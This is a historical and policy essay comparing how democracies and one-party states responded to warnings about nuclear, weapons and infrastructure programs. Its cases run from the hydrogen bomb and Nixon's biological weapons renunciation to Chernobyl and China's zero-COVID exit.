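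Speer asked Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, whether a nuclear reaction might spread without limit, and did not get a definite answer. Hitler disliked the idea and joked about it. But Ball concludes that German scientists held back because they doubted they could finish in time, and Popp and colleagues also give time and cost as the obstacles. Popp and colleagues argue that there was never a bomb program to cancel, since nobody in Germany had worked out how a bomb would function. The historian Mark Walker disagrees, and thinks the scientists did as much as they could with what they had.

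Either way, Germany had little money at stake in the decision. It spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2. This fits Qian and Xu's argument that a centralized state finds it easier to refuse a project early than to abandon it late. The decision does not suggest that the regime was cautious. The same regime built the V-2, an inaccurate rocket that did not change the course of the war, and about 20,000 forced laborers died building it.

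### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The United States had a better opportunity to consider a warning in 1949, when it was at peace. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian successor to the Manhattan Project, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use an atomic explosion to make hydrogen fuse and could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. No one had a working design yet, and the committee existed to give this kind of advice.

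In October the committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program. Most members added that the United States should never build such a bomb, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets used one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light." They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop one. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors because other countries could detect a test.

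This time the warning reached the President, but on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. By later accounts, he asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build one, heard that they could, and ended the meeting within minutes. When the favored design turned out not to work, the program kept pursuing the bomb, and in early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked.

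The United States had another chance to stop the hydrogen bomb program before the first test. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, proposed postponing the test and seeking an agreement with the Soviets not to test hydrogen bombs. Bush also thought it wrong to hold the test just before a presidential election and leave the winner to deal with the consequences. Senior officials rejected the proposal in October, mainly because they did not trust the Soviets to hold back. The historian Barton Bernstein reconstructed the episode in *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989).

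Truman himself would have liked a short delay until after the election. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission flew to the Pacific to see whether this was possible, and learned that bad weather could stretch a delay of a few days into weeks. Truman let the date stand, and the bomb destroyed the island of Elugelab on 1 November, three days before the election. The Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

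### Sakharov's protests

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had no more success with his own government. In 1958 he calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill thousands of people through long-term radiation effects. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a meeting of weapons scientists that he would end the nuclear test moratorium begun in 1958. Sakharov's *Memoirs* (1990) describes a note he sent Khrushchev saying that new tests would mainly help the Americans. Khrushchev replied at dinner, in front of everyone, that scientists should leave politics to politicians. The tests resumed, and that October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb that Sakharov had helped design.

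In 1962 Sakharov tried to prevent a single nuclear test. Two Soviet weapons laboratories had developed very similar bombs, and he argued that testing both would kill people for nothing. He appealed to the minister in charge and then telephoned Khrushchev, but the test went ahead. One order could have stopped it, but nobody with the authority to give that order wanted to, even though Sakharov had unusually good access to the leadership and was asking for very little.

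### Did central direction or rivalry keep the programs going?

This history can be read as showing that central direction created momentum that nobody could stop. The strongest evidence comes from 1944 and 1945. The government had built enormous plants in secret, the people in charge feared for their reputations if it did not use the bomb, and the scientists could not easily find out that the original reason for the program no longer applied. Popp and colleagues think the program had so much momentum by 1944 that stopping it was not an option.

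The other reading is that war and rivalry kept the work going, and that any organization would have continued. The hydrogen bomb is better evidence for this than the first atomic bombs. In January 1950 there were no hydrogen bomb plants to justify and no working design, and the official advisers opposed the program, but Truman approved it because the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb. Existing institutions pushed for it too, since the military, some weapons scientists and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb, but their case would have been much weaker without a Soviet program.

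Germany was fighting the same war and declined to build a bomb, so war alone does not explain the outcome either. The Manhattan Project could drop work when its leaders saw no use for it. Groves ended research on separating uranium with centrifuges, and in 1943 scientists gave up a plan for radioactive poisons after deciding Germany was unlikely to use them. These cases suggest the leaders had enough control to stop. In 1945 they did not want to, because they were still at war with Japan and already thinking about the Soviet Union.

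Rivalry therefore seems to better explain why the United States wanted these weapons, while central direction helps explain why warnings had so little effect in 1945. Neither program shows whether competing firms would have stopped, since no firm was free to build and sell atomic bombs. DuPont, which ran Hanford for a fee of one dollar, came closest to making a private decision to stop. It insisted on leaving after the war and did so in 1946, and General Electric took over the reactors.

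## When have elected governments cancelled their own large programs?

Between 1961 and 1993, the United States ended at least five of its own large research programs, most of them after spending $1 billion or more. The table lists spending in the dollars of the time. Adjusted for inflation, the nuclear-powered aircraft cost more than the particle collider.

Most large projects have critics from the start, so dating the first serious warning takes some judgment. The dates below mark the first time a specific reason to stop or reconsider came from a senior official, a government test or estimate, or a large group of scientists.

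| Program | Spent | First serious warning | End | Who decided | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | $1.04 billion | 1953: defense secretary cancels test flights | 1961 (8 years) | President Kennedy | No useful aircraft in prospect |
| Offensive biological weapons | roughly $0.7 billion | 1967: petition from about 5,000 scientists | 1969 (under 3 years) | President Nixon | Little military value, uncontrollable effects |
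| Supersonic transport | about $1 billion | 1964: noise tests over Oklahoma City | 1971 (7 years) | Congress, against Nixon's wishes | Cost and weak sales prospects, with noise and pollution |
| Clinch River breeder reactor | about $1.7 billion | 1977: President Carter tries to cancel it | 1983 (6 years) | Congress, against President Reagan's wishes | Cost |
| Superconducting Super Collider | about $2 billion | 1990: sharply higher cost estimate | 1993 (under 4 years) | Congress, against President Clinton's wishes | Cost |

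### Fifteen years on a nuclear-powered aircraft

The US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could reach any target in the world. In 1948 a study group run by MIT judged that such an aircraft was feasible but would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion, according to the chronology *Giving Wings To The Atom*. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson cancelled a plan for test flights, according to a history from Edwards Air Force Base, but work on reactors and engines continued. Two years later the Air Force issued a formal requirement for a nuclear bomber that would enter service in 1963.

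By December 1956, an assistant secretary of defense had put the chance of reaching the required performance on time at "almost nil." After a meeting with President Eisenhower that month, the government dropped the bomber but continued the research. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later divided the years from 1952 to 1961 into eight phases with different aims, one of which lasted two months. It also found $17 million worth of facilities that had been used little or not at all for their intended purpose, including a new test building in Idaho that had served only for storage.

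Officials still disagreed about the nuclear aircraft program in 1959. That July, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission reported that his advisers thought a reactor for an experimental aircraft was now possible. The same month, the Pentagon's director of research wrote that the program had spent most of its $900 million on shortcuts to an early flight. He thought it was still at least four years away from a reactor and engine that could "just barely fly."

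Kennedy ended the nuclear-powered aircraft program in March 1961, two months after taking office. He said that after nearly 15 years a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. General Electric, which was developing one of the two propulsion systems, blamed the lack of a specific military requirement. Long-range missiles were by then taking over the bomber's role, and the program had lost its purpose. Kennedy's decision did not depend on the danger of a reactor crashing.

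### Two supersonic airliners

In June 1963 Kennedy committed the government to developing an airliner that would fly faster than sound, the supersonic transport (SST). Boeing won the contract to design it, and taxpayers covered most of the development cost. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how residents would react to sonic booms. About a quarter of them told interviewers they could not live with the noise.

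The noise was also a financial problem. If governments banned supersonic flight over land, airlines would need far fewer of the planes, so the harm to people on the ground would become a loss for the manufacturers. This threat began to affect the program before any American ban existed, because investors and legislators expected one. By 1971 opponents had also raised the fear that exhaust from a large fleet would damage the ozone layer. The House had just begun to record how each member voted on amendments of this kind, which made it harder to support the plane quietly.

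Both chambers of Congress voted against further funding for the supersonic transport (SST) in March 1971, the Senate by 51 to 46. Nixon, the aerospace companies and their unions had all lobbied to continue the program. In May the House narrowly voted to revive it, but the Senate refused.

Britain and France had started Concorde, their own supersonic airliner, under a treaty they signed in November 1962. The treaty had no exit clause, largely because British ministers wanted to stop the French from leaving. A new Labour government took office in October 1964, found the country short of foreign currency and told the French government it wanted to reconsider the project. The French refused. The British government's lawyers warned that France could take the case to the International Court of Justice and win heavy damages, and in January 1965 Britain agreed to continue.

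Less than three months later, the same cabinet cancelled the TSR-2, a British bomber that had already flown but was not protected by a treaty. The government also thought it could buy an American substitute for the bomber, so the two cases are not fully comparable. But the contrast suggests that the treaty did much to save Concorde.

In the winter of 1964, ministers were worried about damages that Britain would owe only if it left the Concorde project. Psychologists use Concorde as a standard example of the sunk cost effect, which fits some of the later decisions, but these damages were a future cost. The British and French governments eventually spent more than £1 billion on developing Concorde, compared with an early estimate of about £170 million, and only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service.

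### A reactor and a particle collider

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. In 1970 Congress authorized a demonstration breeder on the Clinch River in Tennessee. President Carter tried to cancel it in April 1977, three months after taking office, mainly because he feared that trade in plutonium would help more countries build nuclear weapons. Congress kept funding it, and President Reagan supported it after he took office in 1981.

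By then the economic case was weak because uranium was cheap, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected, and the estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to more than $3 billion. Environmental groups opposed the reactor alongside conservatives who objected to the subsidy. In October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against more money, which ended the project. Carter had warned of the danger when Clinch River was cheaper, but his warning did not stop it. Congress later ended it over cost, under a president who did not share Carter's concern.

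The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator planned for a 54-mile ring under Texas. It posed no serious danger to the public, but its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $10 billion in 1993, while Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. The House voted to end it in 1992, but the Senate restored the money. Both chambers voted the same way in 1993, and that October the House rejected the compromise that would have kept it funded. By then, contractors had dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

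### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons are the only case of the five in which the government gave up something that already worked. On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense. He cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences." *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how his administration reached this decision and what followed.

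The program began in 1942 and attracted little public attention for most of its life. That changed in March 1968, when about 6,000 sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after an accident in a test of nerve gas, a chemical rather than a biological weapon. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, began asking what else the Army was testing, and Congress moved to restrict open-air tests and cut funds. The United States was also facing intense criticism for spraying herbicides in Vietnam, according to a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Ed Regis's history of the program.

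Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted a policy on chemical and biological weapons that he could defend. In April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for a review, which Kissinger ordered in May. The review took six months, involved every relevant agency and had to consider what each weapon was for as well as whether to keep it. A panel of the President's science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped to organize the 1967 petition, also sent his arguments directly to Kissinger, a former colleague.

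The review concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. Germs take days to make people ill, and wind and sunlight affect how many people they reach, so a commander could not rely on them in a battle. They could also spread to friendly troops or civilians. If another country attacked with germs, the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

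The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have preferred to keep some biological weapons capability, but they did not fight hard for it. No service had built its war plans around these weapons, the budget was small by Pentagon standards, and the secretary of defense favored giving them up. The Chiefs cared more about chemical weapons, which Nixon let them keep. He renounced only the first use of lethal chemicals, and he excluded the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

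Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, according to the review in Issues in Science and Technology. The review suggests that Nixon's announcement was partly meant to mislead other countries into thinking such weapons were not worth the effort, since poorer states might otherwise acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. This explanation is compatible with the weapons having low military value for the United States. It could already kill huge numbers of people without them, so it gained little by having them and stood to lose a lot if many other countries did.

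The people in the program also lost little when it ended. In 1971 Nixon turned part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research center, which kept some of the staff and buildings in use. Toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, were a harder question. The Army wanted to treat them as chemicals and keep them, but Nixon renounced them as well in February 1970.

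Despite President Nixon's order to end the US biological weapons program, a CIA official kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, and the Senate learned of it only in 1975. No outside inspector had checked that the agency complied. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections either, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own program.

### How often do federal programs end?

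Five famous cancellations don't show how common cancellation is. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tried to measure this by following every federal domestic program that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They concluded that Congress often restructures or ends programs, and is most likely to do so when its partisan makeup differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them.

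The risk in any single year is still low. According to University of Chicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, each of 2,059 programs had about a 1% chance per year of ending outright during its first ten years, and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. Over the decade, those rates compound to about a 10% chance of ending and a 33% to 40% chance of either outcome. After ten years, the risk fell as interest groups and agencies built up around the programs.

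In the model in Carpenter and Lewis (2004), *Political Learning from Rare Events*, politicians wait to learn how an agency performs before ending it, because ending it is costly and hard to reverse. In this model, the risk of termination therefore rises at first and falls later, contrary to the older view that it simply declines with age.

Three of the five programs in the table were more than ten years old when they ended, and the biological weapons program was 27, so age did not prevent their cancellation. But most of the domestic programs that Berry and colleagues studied provide grants or services, and a program that pays benefits to many people may be harder to end than one that is still developing a machine.

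### Weapons that go over budget

Weapons programs provide a closer comparison, because a law requires the Pentagon to consider ending them at a defined point. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the Pentagon must tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon rises past set limits. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) puts the current threshold for a "significant" breach at an increase of 15% over the latest approved estimate or 30% over the original one. For a "critical" breach, the thresholds are 25% and 50%, respectively.

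In 2009 Congress made cancellation the default after a critical cost breach. The program must end unless the secretary of defense certifies within 60 days that it is essential to national security, that the new cost estimate is reasonable and that it is a higher priority than the programs whose funding will be cut to pay for it. The secretary must also certify that its managers can control further cost growth and that no cheaper alternative would do the job. If the program continues, the department must restructure it and approve its development again.

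Very few major US defense programs have been cancelled for breaching cost limits. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) reports 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009. They occurred in 47 of 134 major programs, and 18 programs breached more than once. Two programs, a reconnaissance helicopter and a Navy missile defense system, ended because the Pentagon declined to recertify them after a breach. Five others also ended, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the cause. Breaches therefore ended between 4% and 15% of the programs that had them.

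The later figures are similar. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counted 37 breaches after the start of 2007, of which 24 were critical. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, reports that only four of the 37 led to termination through the law. At least 20 of the 24 critical breaches therefore ended in a decision to continue, probably in part because the person who certifies a program also runs the department that wants it.

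Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. Better estimates could explain the decline, but managers can also avoid a breach without fixing anything. The Marine Corps reportedly cut its planned purchase of one attack helicopter from 105 to 58 to stay under the critical limit. A program can also breach a limit without being mismanaged. When the Air Force halved its order for a small bomb, the cost of making each one fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the average cost including development rose by 17% because the fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs.

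The most prominent recent case is Sentinel, the missile that will replace the 1970s-era Minuteman III. It breached the limit in 2024, and POGO puts its cost growth at 81%. The secretary of defense certified it anyway. The Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development and began restructuring the program, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the first flight is now due in March 2028, four years late. Wolfe (2026) reports in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the Pentagon was close to approving development again in December 2026. The law forced officials to reconsider Sentinel and slowed the program, but did not make them cancel it.

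### Did a separate legislature make the difference?

A common argument is that democracies stop bad programs because people outside the program can force a decision. Opponents can campaign, courts can intervene and a legislature can refuse funding. The SST, Clinch River and the collider support the point about legislatures, because Congress stopped all three when the president wanted to continue. A president who controlled the budget would have kept them going, at least for a while.

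Congress also kept some programs going. It funded Clinch River for six years after Carter tried to end it, and members of its atomic energy committee had been among the nuclear aircraft's main supporters. Since 1974, American law has generally required presidents to spend what Congress appropriates, so a president who sees a danger may not be able to stop a program alone. But both chambers must agree each year to keep funding a program, so the House could end the collider even though the Senate and Clinton wanted to continue it.

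No court ended any of the five programs. But in 1973 a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to publish an environmental study of its whole breeder program, which gave opponents material to use in Congress. Public campaigns mattered most for the SST, whose noise anyone could hear. Campaigners had less information to use when a program was secret, and McCarthy began asking about germ weapons only after thousands of sheep had died.

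Britain's cancellation of the TSR-2 shows that a government can stop a large program without a separate legislature, since the cabinet controlled its majority in Parliament. The British case and several of the American ones involved new leaders. Kennedy and Nixon cancelled programs in their first year in office, Carter tried to in his, and the Labour cabinet was six months old. Like the bank managers who wrote off their predecessors' bad loans, these leaders had not started the programs they wanted to end. Regular elections may therefore help governments stop programs as much as divided power does.

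### Danger or cost?

Danger was the main reason Carter tried to end Clinch River, but his attempt failed. It was not a main reason for ending the nuclear aircraft or the collider. With the SST, danger and money are hard to separate, because the noise was one reason the plane would lose money. If the airliner had been expected to make large profits despite the noise, the Senate's 51 to 46 vote might well have gone the other way.

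That leaves biological weapons as the best example of a government stopping a program because it was dangerous. Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons, however, suggests that danger alone was not enough. Nerve gas was also horrifying, and it had caused the accident that brought both kinds of weapons to public attention, but the Army thought it needed chemical weapons to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. The United States resumed making them in 1987 and did not finish destroying its stockpile until July 2023.

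## Do one-party states stop faster or slower?

A one-party state can stop a program quickly because no court, legislature or opposition party can overrule its leaders. In 2011, for example, China suspended approvals of new nuclear reactors five days after the Fukushima disaster began in Japan. But a one-party state may also learn of a danger late, because officials whose careers depend on its leaders are reluctant to bring them bad news. Soviet engineers knew of a dangerous defect in their reactors for more than two years before one exploded at Chernobyl.

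### Why bad news may not reach the top

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in 1998. A ruler who punishes critics hears less criticism, so he knows less about how many people oppose him and is less secure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that repression also hides a ruler's popularity from his opponents. If they can't tell how many people agree with them, they may not dare to act, so the ruler's ignorance may endanger him less than it seems. His opponents' ignorance doesn't protect him from technical dangers, since a badly designed reactor can explode whether or not anyone knows about the flaw.

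Canice Prendergast's 1993 model is closer to the problem of technical warnings. A worker knows something that his supervisor doesn't, but his career depends on her opinion of him, so he shades his report toward what she already believes. Some information is lost, but if she understands what he is doing, she can allow for it, and her decisions won't be wrong in any consistent direction.

In practice it is hard to know how much to discount exaggerated reports. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, compare the harvests that 22 Chinese provinces reported for 1958 with later estimates of the true figures. Shandong reported about four times its real harvest, while Jilin exaggerated by only 13%, so Beijing could not have corrected both figures with the same discount.

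### How many agencies have to agree?

Researchers who interviewed Chinese officials in the 1980s found a lot of bargaining, which casts doubt on the assumption that one-party states stop quickly because an order from the top settles the matter. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described the institutions behind this bargaining in 1988, in a model now known as "fragmented authoritarianism." *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) describes authority as divided everywhere below the very top. A large project often needs the agreement of several ministries and provinces, none of which can give orders to the others, so each has something like a veto. Many local governments also have money from outside the central budget, which makes them less responsive to Beijing.

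Bargaining of this kind could prevent a dangerous project from starting, but it could also protect one that already has jobs and budgets attached. The model rests mainly on interviews in economic agencies, and no foreign scholar had regular access to ministers or anyone above them. Lieberthal also describes the army as virtually a separate state within the system. The model is therefore probably a better guide to dams and railways than to weapons.

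### Seven cases

The table covers seven Soviet and Chinese cases. Several are not research programs, but in each, a government had committed to a course of action and then received a warning.

| Case | Warning | Response | Delay | What forced it | Did work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Late 1958: Mao acknowledges starvation | Early 1961: national famine relief | Over 2 years | Millions of deaths | Not in the same form |
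| Chernobyl-type reactors | 1976: commission asks for faster shutdown | Mid-1986: design changes | 10 years | The explosion | Yes, within 6 months |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1979: fatal anthrax leak | 1992: Yeltsin orders an end | 13 years | Defectors, foreign pressure, Soviet collapse | May never have fully stopped |
| Northern river diversion | Early 1980s: scientists and writers object | August 1986: cancellation | About 5 years | New leader, cost, open debate | No |
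| New Chinese reactors | March 2011: Fukushima | Approvals suspended | 5 days | Disaster abroad | After 19 months, on the coast |
| Chinese high-speed rail | July 2011: fatal crash | New approvals suspended, speeds cut | 18 days | The crash and public anger | New lines in 2012, top speed in 2017 |
| Zero-COVID | May 2022: WHO calls it unsustainable | December 2022: most controls end | 7 months | Omicron, cost, protests | No |

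### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialize China. The government merged farms into huge communes, and about 41 million people left farm work within a year. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the highest claimed wheat yield rose from about 15 tons per hectare in early June to 64 tons in September.

Some senior officials knew the numbers were inflated. That November the vice premier for agriculture explicitly allowed for exaggeration and still promised Mao at least 375 million tons of grain. The real harvest was about 200 million tons. The head of the statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

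When party leaders met at Lushan in July 1959, Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, wrote Mao a letter criticizing the campaign and the false reporting, though according to Fan and colleagues it did not mention famine. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), Mao complained about comrades who wanted to hear "only good things" and advised them to listen. Peng soon lost his post. Mao then started a harsh campaign against anyone he considered too cautious, and local officials kept reporting large harvests.

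The real harvest fell by 15% in 1959, but the state took at least 10% more grain from the countryside than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tons. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Beijing began systematic relief only in early 1961. It could have begun earlier, since state granaries held 16.5 million tons in 1960.

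Historians disagree about how much Mao knew about the famine. Fan and colleagues tested this indirectly by looking at who controlled the grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send elsewhere, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. By 1959 the provinces with the worst famine were selling more back, so their officials evidently knew. Beijing did not take less from those provinces until 1961, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the central government didn't know.

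The same pattern would appear if Beijing had known and chosen not to help. In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Bernstein shows that Mao condemned starvation and deaths from overwork in late autumn 1958 and recognized that political pressure on officials was a major cause. After Lushan, he revived the policies he had condemned. He expressed concern again in spring 1960 but did not push hard enough to stop the abuses.

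Fan and colleagues reply that Mao would not knowingly have let so many peasants die, because they were his main supporters, and that he reversed course once he understood the scale. He learned of the deaths in Xinyang prefecture only in October 1960, though at least a million people had died there by April. The two accounts are partly compatible. False figures hid how bad the famine was, but Mao already knew enough in 1958 to see where his policies were leading, and he punished the colleague who pressed him to change them, so better statistics alone might not have been enough to make him change course.

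### What Soviet engineers knew before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a large Soviet design cooled by boiling water. It had two serious flaws. The first was that, under some conditions, steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The second was in the rods that operators lowered into the core to stop the reaction. A length of graphite hung below each rod's absorbing section, and when the rod was fully raised, there was water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, and the reaction at the bottom of the core could accelerate for several seconds. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly increase the reactor's power.

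*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a panel advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints a Soviet commission's account of earlier warnings. In November 1975, an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing fault, but specialists who reviewed the design in 1976 wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody built one before 1986, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had happened at Leningrad.

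Engineers discovered the rod problem in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the one at Chernobyl that later exploded. The chief engineering organization told all RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, and the panel thinks people forgot about it.

The warnings did reach people who could have changed the reactors, so this case does not fit the simplest version of the information problem. Those people had little reason to act. Until 1984, the ministry in charge of the design also contained the nuclear safety regulator, and some of the fixes were expensive. *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* (Los Angeles Times, August 1986) explained that one fix, using more highly enriched fuel, made the plants less economical to run. The Soviet commission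 also concluded that the designers had not worked out how bad the consequences could be.

The government announced the main technical changes less than six weeks after the explosion, and two of the three surviving Chernobyl reactors were running again by the end of the year. Soviet officials took longer to give an honest account of the cause. When Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna that August, they blamed the operators and left out the defect in the control rods. A Soviet commission did not correct this until 1991. Its chairman told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who appointed him had warned of "serious political consequences."

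### A weapons program that survived a treaty and a fatal leak

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, two years after Nixon gave up American biological weapons. A few months later, it signed the treaty banning such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some of them could produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order to start.

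Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the program's expansion to a small group of people. Soviet biology lagged behind the West, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov used the military's interest in genetic engineering to get support for his field. Some defense ministry officials argued, much as Nixon's advisers had, that germ weapons solved no military problem and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. But the Politburo, the party's top committee, left most military decisions to the ministry. Because of strict secrecy, only a few members of the General Staff knew about the program, so hardly anyone was in a position to object. The official records are still classified, so Zilinskas relies mainly on interviews with civilian scientists who did not attend the high-level meetings.

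In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, who ran the regional Communist Party at the time, said in 1992 that he had complained to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and that Andropov had told the defense minister to "liquidate these facilities completely" (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Yeltsin later learned that the military had moved the work to another region. He had reason to present himself as an opponent of the program, but other evidence confirms that it continued.

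Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, also failed to stop the biological weapons program. From November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else, but the destruction apparently did not start until 1989. In October that year Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Leitenberg finds that military officers habitually lied to Gorbachev, but also that he knew the program existed and denied it to foreign leaders. He was losing control of the country and needed the support of hard-liners.

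In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the biological weapons program inherited from the Soviet Union, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. That September the United States and Britain said the program was still running. Foreign aid later helped convert the civilian facilities to ordinary research, and outsiders could visit them, but as of 2014 the three main military laboratories were still closed to inspectors.

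### Cancelling a canal before anyone built it

The Soviet leadership gave up one enormous project before it caused a disaster. Planners wanted to divert some of the water from rivers that flow to the Arctic to irrigate farms in the dry south. In 1971 engineers set off three nuclear charges in the Urals to start digging a canal for one version of the plan.

By the early 1980s, scientists and well-known writers were warning that the planned river diversions would flood northern land and might affect the climate. The project was also becoming harder to justify, because the Caspian Sea, which planners had wanted to refill, had been rising since the late 1970s. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and loosened censorship, so newspapers could print the objections. In August 1986 the leadership cancelled the work but allowed research to continue. The Chernobyl disaster four months earlier had added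 a huge expense to the budget, which probably made the decision easier.

Cancelling the plan was not easy, because the water ministry employed more than a million people and had lobbied hard for it. But construction of the main Siberian canal had not begun, so the state could cancel the project more easily than if it had been half built, as Qian and Xu's theory predicts.

### Reactors and trains in China

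After the Fukushima disaster began on 11 March 2011, China's cabinet ordered safety inspections of all nuclear plants and stopped approving new ones. The pause was partial, because work continued on more than two dozen reactors that already had permission. The government resumed approvals for coastal sites in October 2012. Inland sites, where an accident could contaminate rivers that supply drinking water, had to wait until at least 2015, and the government had still not approved any a decade after Fukushima.

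Four months after the freeze, on 23 July 2011, one high-speed train ran into another near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The railway ministry had built the network very fast, and it both ran the trains and oversaw its own safety. That spring, after the party removed the railway minister for corruption, the ministry had announced that it would cut top speeds from 350 to 300 kilometers an hour. After the crash, pictures of workers burying part of a wrecked carriage spread on social media, and even state media criticized the ministry. On 10 August the cabinet suspended approvals of new lines and ordered safety checks and further speed cuts. An official inquiry later found serious flaws in the signaling equipment and blamed 54 officials.

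The slowdown did not last long. Railway construction picked up again in 2012, and trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometers an hour in September 2017. By then China had about 25,000 kilometers of high-speed line, more than the rest of the world combined.

### Ending zero-COVID overnight

China's zero-COVID policy used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stop every outbreak. It saved many lives in 2020 and 2021 but became much harder to sustain in 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant arrived. Shanghai was under lockdown for about two months that spring. On 10 May the head of the World Health Organization said the policy was not sustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media.

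The government eased some rules on 11 November. Two weeks later, at least ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for slowing the rescue. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On 7 December the government ended most controls. The protests were the most visible cause, but Omicron was already spreading out of control and local governments were running short of money, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

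A democracy would have struggled to reverse such a large policy so quickly. But the speed also did harm, because by late November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and the government had not used the preceding months to raise that share. Hong Xiao and colleagues at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center estimated in 2023 that 1.87 million more people aged 30 and over died in the following two months than expected. China officially counted about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks.

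### Public disasters and private warnings

These cases broadly suggest that one-party states act quickly after a visible disaster and poorly on private warnings. The delays are not directly comparable, though, because those for Fukushima and Wenzhou are measured from the disaster itself. Chernobyl allows a fairer comparison, since the same officials dealt with the same reactor design before and after the explosion. They went ten years without installing a faster shutdown system, then announced changes within six weeks of the explosion.

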